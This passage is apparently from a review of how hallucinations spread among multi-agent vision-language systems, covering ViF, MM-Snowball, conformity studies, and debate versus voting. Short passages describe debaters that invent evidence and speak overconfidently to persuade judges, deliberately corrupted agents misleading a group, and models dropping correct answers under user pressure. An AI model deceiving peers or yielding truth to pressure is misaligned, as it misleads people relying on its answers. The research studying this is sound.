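### Why fixes for single models fell short

Agents that hallucinate less should pass on fewer false descriptions. Yu and colleagues tested this by applying five methods for reducing hallucination in a single model to LLaVA-NeXT-7B in the circular structure. The methods change how a model distributes its attention or picks its next word. The researchers measured how each group changed, averaged over five hallucination benchmarks.

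| Method | Change in benchmark results | Change in snowballing score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MemVR | −2.6% | +18.4% |
| VISTA | −1.1% | +3.1% |
| FarSight | −0.5% | −5.4% |
| DeCo | −1.0% | −3.8% |
| TAME | −1.6% | −3.7% |
| ViF | +3.8% | −39.8% |

The averages combine small gains on easy tasks with losses on hard ones. Four of the five single-model methods slightly improved accuracy on POPE, but all five lowered the results and raised the snowballing score on MMHal-Bench and HallusionBench, which require longer or trickier answers.

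MemVR's poor results are a problem for the explanation based on attention. The method feeds visual information back into the model when the model is uncertain, so it should help if agents make errors because their attention to the image has faded. Yu and colleagues suggest that such methods leave the exchange of text unchanged and may even strengthen the models' preference for text, but they did not test this. A model may also seldom become uncertain after reading a peer's confident description, in which case MemVR would not activate when it is needed.

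### Passing vision tokens between agents

ViF (visual flow) passes some of an agent's vision tokens, along with its text, to the next agent.

1. It selects the vision tokens whose attention peaked in the middle layers of the previous agent.
2. A small additional network combines these tokens $\mathcal{R}$ with the instruction tokens $\mathcal{I}$, so that they reflect the question as well as the picture. Only the first $n$ outputs are kept, where $n$ is the number of selected tokens: $\hat{\mathcal{R}} = f(\mathcal{R} \oplus \mathcal{I})[:n]$.
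3. The next agent receives these tokens between its own vision tokens and its instructions.
4. Inside each agent, ViF sharpens the differences between attention weights in the middle layers. It also moves a tenth of the attention on instructions and inactive vision tokens to the other vision tokens. In the late layers it moves attention back from the image to the instructions.

The sharpening divides the scores by 0.8 before they become weights, so a token that had twice the weight of another now has $2^{1/0.8} \approx 2.4$ times as much. Some newer models use faster attention software that does not store the weights. For these, ViF selects tokens by the length of their key vectors and adds some of their neighbors.

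The next agent already has the image, and if it runs on the same model, it starts from the same vision tokens. It mostly learns from ViF which parts of the image mattered to its predecessor. This could help with a misreading, because an agent that learns its peer was looking at the white rectangle has a reason to examine the rectangle again. But an invented object has no corresponding part of the image to re-examine.

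ViF improved average results in every structure, by 2.4% to 3.8% for the six models with about 7 billion parameters and by 3.6% to 4.4% for four larger ones. It reduced the snowballing score by 34% to 40%. In the circular structure with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, errors on POPE fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. But much of the problem remained. On CHAIR, the share of image captions that mention at least one absent object fell only from 43.0% to 41.2%.

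ViF's benefit depended on the number of turns, which supports the proposed cause. With a single agent, ViF made little difference, and some of the single-model methods did better. As turns were added, the groups with ViF kept improving while the others declined. This pattern also suggests that the gains didn't come simply from extra training. ViF requires two stages of training, the second of which retrains the language model itself, but if this had raised scores for reasons unrelated to communication, a single agent should have gained as well.

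Yu and colleagues came closest to planting an error. They gave agents a masked or entirely wrong image somewhere in turns two to four, then followed the group for up to 20 turns. Groups with ViF recovered better than groups that passed on only text. This suggests that what agents wrote in response to the bad image continued to mislead later agents.

It is less clear which part of ViF improves accuracy. With the relayed tokens but without the changes to attention, accuracy on POPE was 91.9%, compared with 91.0% without ViF and 93.3% with all of it, so the relay alone accounted for less than half of the gain. The researchers also report conflicting HallusionBench scores for ViF without the shift of attention in the middle layers. The score is 54.4 in one table and 48.2 in another, where the corresponding setting is zero. That difference is larger than ViF's total gain of 2.6 points on the benchmark.

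Not every kind of visual message helps. Passing on an average of the vision tokens lowered the HallusionBench score from 53.1 to 46.7. Passing on the tokens of whole objects, which separate software had outlined, left the score almost unchanged at 53.4.

ViF slows responses moderately, adding 8% to 13% to the response time of LLaVA-NeXT-7B and less than 4% to that of the 34-billion-parameter version. The restrictions on its use matter more. ViF needs access to a model's internals, which companies that offer models only through an interface do not provide. It also does not directly suit a group of different models, because one model cannot use vision tokens computed by another without some form of translation.

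### How far the attention account reaches

Attention fell as error grew, but longer prompts could cause both. Attention weights also measure influence imperfectly, because a token with a small weight can still change the output greatly. ViF manipulates attention, which provides some evidence that attention plays a causal role, but it also changes the available information. An experiment that kept the text the same length and varied only whether it was true would better separate these possibilities.

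The groups also work differently from the debates that teams of medical agents usually hold. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, so it has its own reading to compare with its peers'. In the chains that Yu and colleagues used, a later actor starts from its predecessor's draft and a critic's suggestions, which probably makes it easier for an error to spread. Chains of 20 turns are also long. Few discussions in the audit by Gu and colleagues went beyond the first round, although a round can contain several turns if the agents read each other in sequence.

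All ten models were open models from the LLaVA and Qwen families, with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The newest was Qwen2.5-VL. The benchmarks consist mostly of everyday pictures. The study therefore provides little evidence about the size of the effect in current large models or in medical images.

### One model over six turns

The MM-Snowball benchmark tests newer models, though each works alone. In the scripted dialogues of Jiang and colleagues, the third turn introduces a false fact about the photograph. The fourth refers to that fact only by a pronoun such as "it", the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from it, and the sixth asks the model to look again. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgments correlated with those of three human experts at above 0.85.

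The table shows the accuracy of five of the 11 models on 2,000 test dialogues. The last column gives the share of dialogues in which the model was right in every turn from three to five.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Right in turns 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 57% | 27% | 9% | 69% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 51% | 24% | 11% | 74% | 3% |
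| GPT-5 | 68% | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 61% | 59% | 65% | 76% | 37% |

Qwen3-VL-32B usually rejected the false statement when it first appeared, but two turns later the model almost always reasoned from it. An agent in a debate might likewise object to a false mention of a clamp in round 2 and still reason from it in round 3 if the word "clamp" remains in the dialogue.

Jiang and colleagues take the recovery in the sixth turn as a sign that the text had suppressed the visual evidence without erasing it. This fits the finding that attention shifts toward text, since the vision tokens are still there and a prompt can direct the model back to them. But the type of question differs between turns, so their accuracies are not strictly comparable, and several models did better in the sixth turn than in the first. The request to look again may also hint that the earlier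 answers were wrong.

Snowballing varies between models, which matters for any general claim about it. Kimi K2.5 was as accurate in the fifth turn as in the first, and Seed-1.6 lost only about 3 points. Both still failed at least once between turns three and five in more than half of the dialogues, but their errors did not build up as those of the smaller models did.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to restore the influence of the image. Their method, CAVR, feeds visual features back into the model when it is uncertain. It also computes a second prediction from the image and the current question without the dialogue history, and it mixes the two predictions:

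$$L_{\text{final}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{full}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{image}}$$

Here $L$ stands for the scores from which the model chooses its next word, and $\alpha$ increases with how much the image changes the prediction. Accuracy in the fifth turn rose only slightly, from 3.15% to 3.50% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.50% to 0.65% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MemVR and DeCo, two of the methods that had failed in groups, did no better here.

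One likely reason is that the question in the fifth turn contains the false fact, which therefore remains after the history is removed. Similarly, if a supervisor in a debate asked the next agent what the clamp implies about the patient, deleting the earlier messages would not help, because the instruction itself would mention the clamp. This is one argument for checking observations early in the process.

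### Chains in which errors shrink

A chain of agents does not always make errors worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied text without images. Two or three language models wrote in sequence about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and everything its predecessors had written. The researchers split the 1,250 responses into individual claims and checked them against reference facts, with help from a language model acting as judge.

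In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall together because an agent can lower the hallucination score by deleting doubtful claims, but some of the claims it deletes or rewrites are true.

Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims by matching each one with its closest counterpart in the next agent's response. Across all handoffs, the next agent corrected 35.2% of the claims and amplified only 7.3%. It weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as hallucinations, deleted 11.4%, and introduced errors into 3.8% that had been correct. The remaining few changed their meaning. If agents corrected 35% of false claims at each handoff and nothing else changed, about 12% would survive five handoffs, compared with 37% in the calculation above.

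The averages for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these chains and LLaMA-3-70B always third, so the fall in the hallucination score from 0.422 to 0.272 could reflect the change of model as well as the change of position. A separate test varied the order. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final hallucination scores were 0.326 and 0.338, about a fifth lower than when it came first, and factual accuracy was 0.789 and 0.791, no lower than when it came first. The chain therefore seems to reduce hallucination, but by less than the main result suggests, and the loss of accuracy may have more to do with LLaMA-3-70B than with the handoffs.

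These results do not carry over directly to images, because a model can check a claim about photosynthesis against what it learned in training, but it cannot check a claim about one particular photograph that way. The paper also describes experiments with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents. These would be the most relevant to whether errors persist, but the paper reports no results for them.

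### A model of spread through a network

Hallucination can also grow in text discussions. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six different agents discuss 1,317 questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA over five rounds. Without any safeguards, hallucination grew by a factor of 1.34, whereas in the three-agent chains it had shrunk by a factor of 0.64. The choice of questions may explain part of the contrast, because TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions and agents cannot correct a misconception that they share. Unlike the agents in the chains, those in the network also read one another's answers repeatedly and could meet the same false claim from several agents.

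Jamshidi treats a false claim somewhat like an infection and measures its spread with a term from epidemiology, the effective reproduction number. The claim keeps spreading if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The number was 1.08 without safeguards and 0.81 with a defense that verifies claims against outside sources, reduces the influence of unreliable agents and isolates some of them. The spread was strongest, at 1.21, in networks where a few agents have many connections.

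Jamshidi models the probability that one agent adopts a claim from another in a given round as

$$P_{\text{adopt}} = \sigma(w_c\, c + w_S\, S - w_D\, D)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here $c$ is the confidence of the agent that makes the claim, $D$ is the disagreement between the two agents, and $S$ is the source's influence due to its position in the network. The weights $w$ set how much each of these counts. If all three weights are 1, the disagreement is 0.2 and the influence is 0.5, a claim made with a confidence of 0.9 has a 0.77 probability of being adopted, and a claim made with a confidence of 0.3 has a 0.65 probability.

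The formula has no constant to set a lower starting point, so if the agents do not disagree, it gives a probability of one half even to a claim with no confidence behind it from a source with no influence. More importantly for images, it has no term for whether the claim is true or whether the receiving agent can check it. A version for visual premises would need at least the probability that an agent looks at the image again and the probability that it then sees the error, both of which appear in the survival calculation.

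## Why agents accept a false claim from a peer

In the temporal bone case, every agent had the photograph, yet none objected to the clamp. The hope behind debate is that someone would. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The agents make different mistakes, so the others are unlikely to share one agent's misreading.
2. At least one agent notices that the claim does not match the image.
3. That agent says so and does not give in.
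4. The others can tell which claim the image supports.

Debate corrects a misreading only if all four premises hold. If each held 80% of the time when the ones before it held, debate would correct only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of misreadings. There is evidence on each premise, but most of it comes from language models that debated text and had no image to check.

### Whether agents make different mistakes

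*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the premise some support. In a text-only task, six language models had to spot errors in responses written by GPT-4. The researchers calculated how many mistakes a pair of models would make if a judge always sided with whichever of the two was right. Such a judge would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes, and the reduction was larger when the two models came from different companies. But the task has only two possible answers, so a partner that guessed at random would remove half the mistakes under the same rule, which makes the range less impressive.

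*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on three general VQA benchmarks. For almost 99% of the questions in VQAv2, the largest benchmark, at least one model was right. But the models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models amount to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark.

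Correlation at this level removes much of the benefit of a vote. Recall the three independent agents with 70% accuracy, whose majority is right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose that on a share $s$ of the questions they are all right or all wrong together, and that they err independently on the rest. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.784\,(1-s) + 0.7\,s = 0.784 - 0.084\,s$$

In this setup, $s$ is also the correlation between any two agents. When $s$ is 0.53, the majority is right 73.9% of the time, and its gain over a single agent shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.9. When $s$ is 0.67, the majority is right 72.8% of the time, and the gain is 2.8 points.

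A majority vote can be less accurate than a single agent if the agents lean toward the same wrong answer. Suppose each of three agents is always right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, but independently misreads the image 60% of the time on the other half. Each agent is 70% accurate overall, but on the hard half the majority is right only $0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 35.2\%$ of the time, so the vote scores 67.6% overall. The correlation between the agents' errors is only 0.43, lower than the values Bugaud measured. Whether a vote helps therefore depends on which questions the agents fail on as well as how often they fail together.

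Bugaud found that the majority outvoted the best single model on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions even though that model was right. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy beat the best model by only 0.4 points on VQAv2 and fell slightly below it on GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger loss from voting on text questions. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best one, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

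Agents that all agree can still share a mistake about an image. In a pilot by Wang and colleagues, three different vision-language models agreed on 192 of 300 questions before any discussion, and they were wrong on 34 of those. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six questions on which three separately trained models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the image. The researchers picked these examples to show that failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Copies of one model should be even less likely to differ in their answers.

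### Whether any agent notices

Each agent still has the image in round 2, and a model can often recover what it overlooked if the prompt directs it back to the picture, as the sixth turn of MM-Snowball showed. Some debate systems, such as *iMAD* (2025), instruct debaters to justify their positions from the image. This does not guarantee that they look, since Asadi and colleagues found that a similar instruction made models describe missing images more often.

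An agent reads its peer's claim together with the image, and the claim may change what the agent reports seeing. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this by pairing each of 499 pictures of strange scenes with a sentence that fitted the ordinary version of the scene and contradicted the picture. The sentences did not come from other agents, but a peer's message reaches a model in the same form.

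The table shows accuracy with the image alone, with the false sentence added, and with a two-step procedure. In that procedure, the model first describes the image without seeing the sentence, then weighs the description against the sentence in a second call.

| Model | Image only | Image and false sentence | Description first, then sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
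| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

Only GPT-5.1 lost accuracy when given a false sentence. The other five models did better with the sentence than without it, perhaps because it gave a clue about which part of the scene the question concerned. The prompt with the sentence also included an instruction to prioritize the image, so the sentence is not the only difference between the first two columns.

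Wording had a large effect too. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences used to get these figures. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o rewrite the false sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Whether a peer's false claim misleads an agent may therefore depend on how the claim is phrased.

The last column is encouraging for debate, because in round 1 each agent also commits to a reading before it sees anyone else's. GPT-5.1 scored 84.2% when the describing step could not see the sentence and 63.7% when it could. Kimi K2.5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 58.8% without the sentence and 64.0% with it. But the prompt for the second call included a rule to prefer a confident description over the text, which a plain debate prompt lacks.

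Earlier work had described a more uniform weakness. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports a "blind faith in text" among older models, most of which followed a text that contradicted the image more than half the time. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting reports. They separate how strong a piece of evidence is from how much weight the model gives to its source. A simple rule of this kind for choosing between "label" and "clamp" is

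$$\log \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{clamp})} = b + w_V e_V - w_T e_T$$

Here $b$ is the model's prior leaning, $e_V$ is the strength of the visual evidence for a label, $e_T$ is the strength of the peer's statement that it is a clamp, and the weights $w_V$ and $w_T$ set how heavily the model weighs images and text. With invented values of $w_V = 1.2$, $w_T = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, a small, blurry object ($e_V = 1$) and a definite statement from the peer ($e_T = 2$) give $1.2 - 1.6 = -0.4$, so the model writes "clamp" even though it weighs images more heavily than text. With a clear view ($e_V = 2$) and the same statement, the result is $+0.8$, and it writes "label". On this account, a peer's false claim is most likely to be accepted where the image is hard to read, which is also where a first agent is most likely to misread it.

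### Whether that agent says so

An agent may read an image correctly and still abandon that reading. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often give up a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicts them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tests for the same effect in 23 open-weight language models, using text-only questions. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading that several peers all agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of free-form factual questions.

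In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), also text-only, a model faced seven peers, including a varying number of allies that did not back the wrong answer. Large models, with at least 27 billion parameters, conformed 7.1% of the time without an ally and less with each ally added. Models of up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8% of the time without an ally and 29.2% with one. Their rate fell to 3.5% only with four allies, when the wrong answer no longer had a majority. In Asch's experiments, a single ally was enough for most people to resist the group. Small models seem to follow the majority instead, and a lone dissenter in a three-agent debate is always outnumbered.

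An agent can give in to its peers without changing its mind. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) describes a text-only case in which Llama3-70B reasoned correctly but still chose the group's wrong answer.

The instructions also affect how much disagreement an agent voices. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent language models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. When friendly instructions told members to seek common ground, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker. When hostile instructions told them to stress-test positions, 10% to 19% did. An outside model that judged the text of the replies mostly confirmed these reports.

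Members rarely changed their own answers. In every type of group, a member's last answer matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. So when a supervisor agent looks for consensus in what the other agents write, as in MAC, the consensus it finds may reflect the tone of the prompts more than the answers the agents would give if asked.

These stable answers may differ from the conformity results because Qian's members faced arguments from individual peers, while models in the conformity experiments faced a unanimous group. Qian's questions also had no right answer, so the study cannot show whether debate corrects errors. An agent that never changes its answer rejects true claims about an image as well as false ones.

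No one seems to have published an Asch experiment with pictures, in which several agents misdescribe an image to a vision-language model. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with words instead of the lines that Asch's subjects compared. In the closest experiments with images, a user pressures the model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes earlier work in which vision-language models revised correct answers under such pressure while ignoring the visual evidence. Models might resist other agents more firmly than users, because they learn in training to satisfy users, or less firmly, because several agents can agree with one another.

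### Whether the others can tell which claim is better

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. That finding is the best reason to expect truth to have an advantage in a debate. Their own text-only results show that the rules of a debate can easily cancel this advantage. They tested three sets of rules on pairs of models and compared each result with that of the stronger model working alone.

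In competitive debate, the two models had to defend opposite answers before a judge. For four of the six pairs, the score for finding errors was 14 to 45 points lower than the stronger model's. Chen and colleagues explain this with game theory. A debater that gains only by convincing the judge, and isn't penalized for what it says, has no reason to tie its messages to the truth. In one possible equilibrium, the messages therefore carry no information and a perfectly rational judge ignores them. Real judges do not ignore the messages, and they were misled by the debaters' invented evidence and overconfident wording.

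In consensus-seeking debate, where the models had to agree, they often repeated each other almost word for word, and the stronger model gave up correct judgments to settle with the weaker one. The result was close to the average of the two.

Under the third set of rules, each debater had to supply evidence the other had missed, concede the other's correct points, and quote the source text. Software checked that the quotations were exact. Only this version's average beat the stronger single model. The quotation check has no direct equivalent for images, because an agent cannot quote a white rectangle and can at most point to where it is.

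An agent that deliberately argues for a false claim can mislead peers and judges in the same way, with invented evidence and a confident tone. Researchers have started to test defenses against this by corrupting some members of a group, as *The Consensus Trap* (2026) does in debates among five agents.

An agent's confidence could help its peers decide whether to accept its claim if confident agents were more often right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of debate, that accuracy rises on average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with accuracy. The second condition may not hold for images. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, stated confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the relevant region, and all six errors in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* were confident.

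*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) measured how often agents in a wrong majority ended up with the right answer on text-only logic problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but one group running the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. Agents in a correct majority kept their answer more than 97% of the time. The ability to recognize a better argument thus varies almost tenfold between models that all readily defer to a correct majority.

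### When discussion raises accuracy

Discussion changes answers in both directions. Let $p$ be the share of right answers before discussion. The correction rate $c$ is the share of wrong answers that discussion turns right, and the corruption rate $d$ is the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Accuracy afterwards is

$$p' = p\,(1-d) + (1-p)\,c$$

It exceeds $p$ only if $(1-p)\,c > p\,d$, which means

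$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For agents that are right 70% of the time, debate raises accuracy only if the correction rate is more than $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.33$ times the corruption rate. With a corruption rate of 10%, a correction rate of 30% raises accuracy from 70% to 72%, but a correction rate of 20% lowers it to 69%. Accuracy falls in the second case, even though a wrong answer is twice as likely to change as a right one, because more of the answers were right to begin with.

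The threshold rises steeply with accuracy, from 1 for agents that are right half the time to 9 for agents that are right 90% of the time. Discussion must therefore be much more selective for more accurate agents to benefit from it.

At 70% accuracy, a corruption rate above about 43% makes the group less accurate even if discussion corrects every wrong answer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a corruption rate of 70.0% for Ministral-3-8B on hard arithmetic problems, also without images. The 22.8% corruption rate from the multiple-choice conformity test would require a correction rate above 53% to break even at the same 70% accuracy. But that test counts only cases in which all the peers were wrong, so the average corruption rate in an ordinary debate should be lower.

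Most text-only studies find that corruption is a serious problem:

- *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) counted more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.
- *SLMJury* (2026), in which small models judged answers, found that incorrect peers swayed the correct agent in 35% to 40% of the cases that began with disagreement.
- *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a debating panel with a single reference model. Where the two differed, the panel was right in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.
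- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong peers caused more harmful revisions than right peers caused helpful ones.

Methods that make agents more stubborn can protect a right answer from wrong peers, but they also tend to stop right peers from correcting a wrong one, as the title of *Conformity Mitigations* suggests. In the formula, they lower both $d$ and $c$.

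### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

A group that debates usually also votes at the end, and the vote alone may explain its success. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote alone on seven text-only benchmarks, using five agents per group. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote without discussion 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%, in the same order. Much of the vote's lead with Qwen came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and this form of debate 76%. On medical exam questions, the debate was about one point ahead.

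They also explain why discussion might be neutral. Their model represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has just read to its counts. Suppose its counts are 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.7. It then reads five answers, each of which is right with probability 0.7. On average 3.5 of them are right, and the new belief is

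$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7$$

An agent's belief may go up or down in a particular debate, but its expected value stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale. The theorem requires that the agent's belief equals the average belief of the peers it reads. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents was indeed roughly flat from round to round.

The result depends on treating every answer as one vote, whatever the reasons behind it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote under other assumptions about how agents learn from one another's responses. The two results are compatible because debate is neutral if agents only count votes, but can help if something else favors the truth. For an image question, the image can do this if the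 agents check it. If they don't, they are close to only counting votes.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into exact accounting, again for text. They split the questions by whether the initial vote was right and, if not, whether at least one agent had the right answer. The gain of debate over voting is

$$G = H R + N I - V L$$

$V$ is the share of questions on which the vote was right, $H$ the share on which it was wrong but some agent was right, and $N$ the share on which no agent was right. $R$ is the rate at which debate reaches the right answer on the questions in $H$, and $I$ is the same rate for those in $N$. $L$ is the rate at which debate turns a right vote into a wrong answer.

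For three independent agents with 70% accuracy, the probability is $V = 0.784$ that a majority is right, $H = 0.189$ that only one agent is right, and $N = 0.027$ that none is. Suppose debate never finds a right answer that no agent had at the start. To beat majority vote, it must then bring the group round to a lone right agent's answer at more than $0.784/0.189 \approx 4.1$ times the rate at which it turns a right majority wrong. Beating a single agent requires a ratio of only 2.33.

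The rates in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* allow a rough estimate of how debate compares with a majority vote, although they describe single agents, not whole groups. If debate turns 3% of correct majorities wrong, it must bring the group to the right answer in about 12% of cases where only one agent starts out right to match the vote's accuracy. Debate would gain about 4 percentage points over the vote at Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of 34.4%, and lose almost 2 at the weakest group's rate of 3.6%.

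Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions with ordinary debate, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. More than three quarters of the difference came from one set of 60 questions on moral scenarios, where the score rose from 30% to 50%. The older, smaller Qwen2.5-3B did not improve through discussion.

### Debate on image questions

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test with images. It covers seven text datasets and six with images. The image datasets are MME (general knowledge), MathVista and MathVision (mathematics), PathVQA (pathology), and MME-Reasoning and VisualPuzzles (reasoning). The researchers drew 500 questions from each and had another model check the answers.

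The experiment compared three ways of using a model without debate and three kinds of debate among copies of it. Without debate, the model answered directly, reasoned step by step, or produced five lines of reasoning and took the majority answer (self-consistency). LLM Debate, from Du and colleagues, uses three agents and two rounds. In Div-MAD, from Liang and colleagues, one agent has to contradict the other. In DMAD, three agents approach the question in different ways, one of which is to answer directly.

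Each cell of the table gives the average accuracy over the six image datasets and then the accuracy on PathVQA, in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Self-consistency | LLM Debate | Div-MAD | DMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 / 45.4 | 41.7 / 26.0 | 44.2 / 27.0 | 47.6 / 42.6 | 39.0 / 25.6 | 48.0 / 46.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 19.0 / 11.2 | 16.1 / 4.6 | 16.8 / 3.4 | 22.0 / 13.2 | 21.4 / 18.0 | 25.0 / 19.4 |
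| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 / 52.0 | 47.9 / 44.4 | 46.4 / 32.0 | 50.9 / 52.0 | 39.1 / 38.4 | 51.1 / 50.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4 / 49.2 | 46.5 / 34.8 | 50.5 / 39.0 | 52.6 / 43.4 | 49.8 / 43.2 | 54.8 / 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 / 39.6 | 38.5 / 14.4 | 39.9 / 18.0 | 43.7 / 29.4 | 37.9 / 21.0 | 44.4 / 37.5 |

Debate helped in several cases. DMAD had the best average with every model and beat the direct answer by 5.4 points with InternVL3-14B and by 6.0 with LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Its 0.1-point advantage with GPT-4o-mini is too small to be meaningful. LLM Debate beat the direct answer with four of the five models. Forced opposition did badly, lowering InternVL3-8B's score by more than 10 points. All debates used far more text, and therefore more computation, than a single answer.

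The largest gain that Li and colleagues highlight is probably a misprint. They report that LLM Debate raised InternVL3-14B's score on VisualPuzzles from 40.2% to 54.2%. The model's average comes to the reported 52.6% only if the second figure is 45.2%, which would make the gain 5 points instead of 14.

On pathology images, LLM Debate did worse than a direct answer with three models, equally well with one, and better only with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose direct answers scored 11.2%. GPT-4o-mini lost 10 points. Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores even more, so the errors may start before any agent reads a peer's answer, since a model that writes more about a slide has more chances to state something the slide does not show. The answer format could also be a cause. DMAD avoided most of the loss, perhaps because one of its agents answers directly.

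This makes self-consistency a weak baseline on images, since all five of its samples reason at length. A fairer comparison would be a vote among five direct answers, which the table doesn't include. M3MAD-Bench therefore shows that some debates beat a single direct answer, but not that they beat a vote among direct answers.

Mixing different models improved results little, if at all. Li and colleagues formed groups of three from the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, presumably one of each, and tested them on three of the image datasets. With LLM Debate, the mixed group scored 61.9%, compared with 62.6% for three copies of the best model and 29.3% for three copies of the worst. They count this as a failure to improve, but it also shows that a model that reads images poorly does not necessarily lower the score much when grouped with two better ones.

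More rounds did not clearly help either. Li and colleagues report that adding agents did help, but on MathVista the scores for two to six agents were 66.6%, 67.8%, 67.2%, 66.4% and 70.2%. The whole increase comes from adding the sixth agent, and with 500 questions each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

*WISE* (2025) also reports that debate works on image questions. It divides the agents into solvers, which propose answers, and reflectors, and it combines models that can read images with models that cannot. Like DMAD, it gives the agents different jobs, which may vary their errors more than swapping one model for another.

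Li and colleagues read 100 failed debates and sorted them by hand according to why they failed. In 65, they found "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce one another's incorrect assumptions. In 17, a correct answer came up but was not selected as the final one. In the remaining 18, either a correct agent conformed to a wrong consensus or the discussion deteriorated. The sample mixes text and image questions, and Li and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two.

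Cases where a correct agent gives in have their own category, so most cases of collective delusion probably had no correct agent to begin with. If so, the most common failure occurs because agents make the same mistake, although debate relies on them making different ones, and teaching them to stand firm would not have prevented it. It is also unclear how much the discussion contributed. Three agents that share a misreading from round 1 will appear to reinforce one another, but a vote without discussion would have produced the same wrong answer.

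## When the judge sees little or nothing of the image

In most of the debates described so far, every agent could see the image, and the group reached its answer by agreement or vote. When the decision goes to a judge outside the group, the debaters may have to convince a judge that cannot check what they say about the image.

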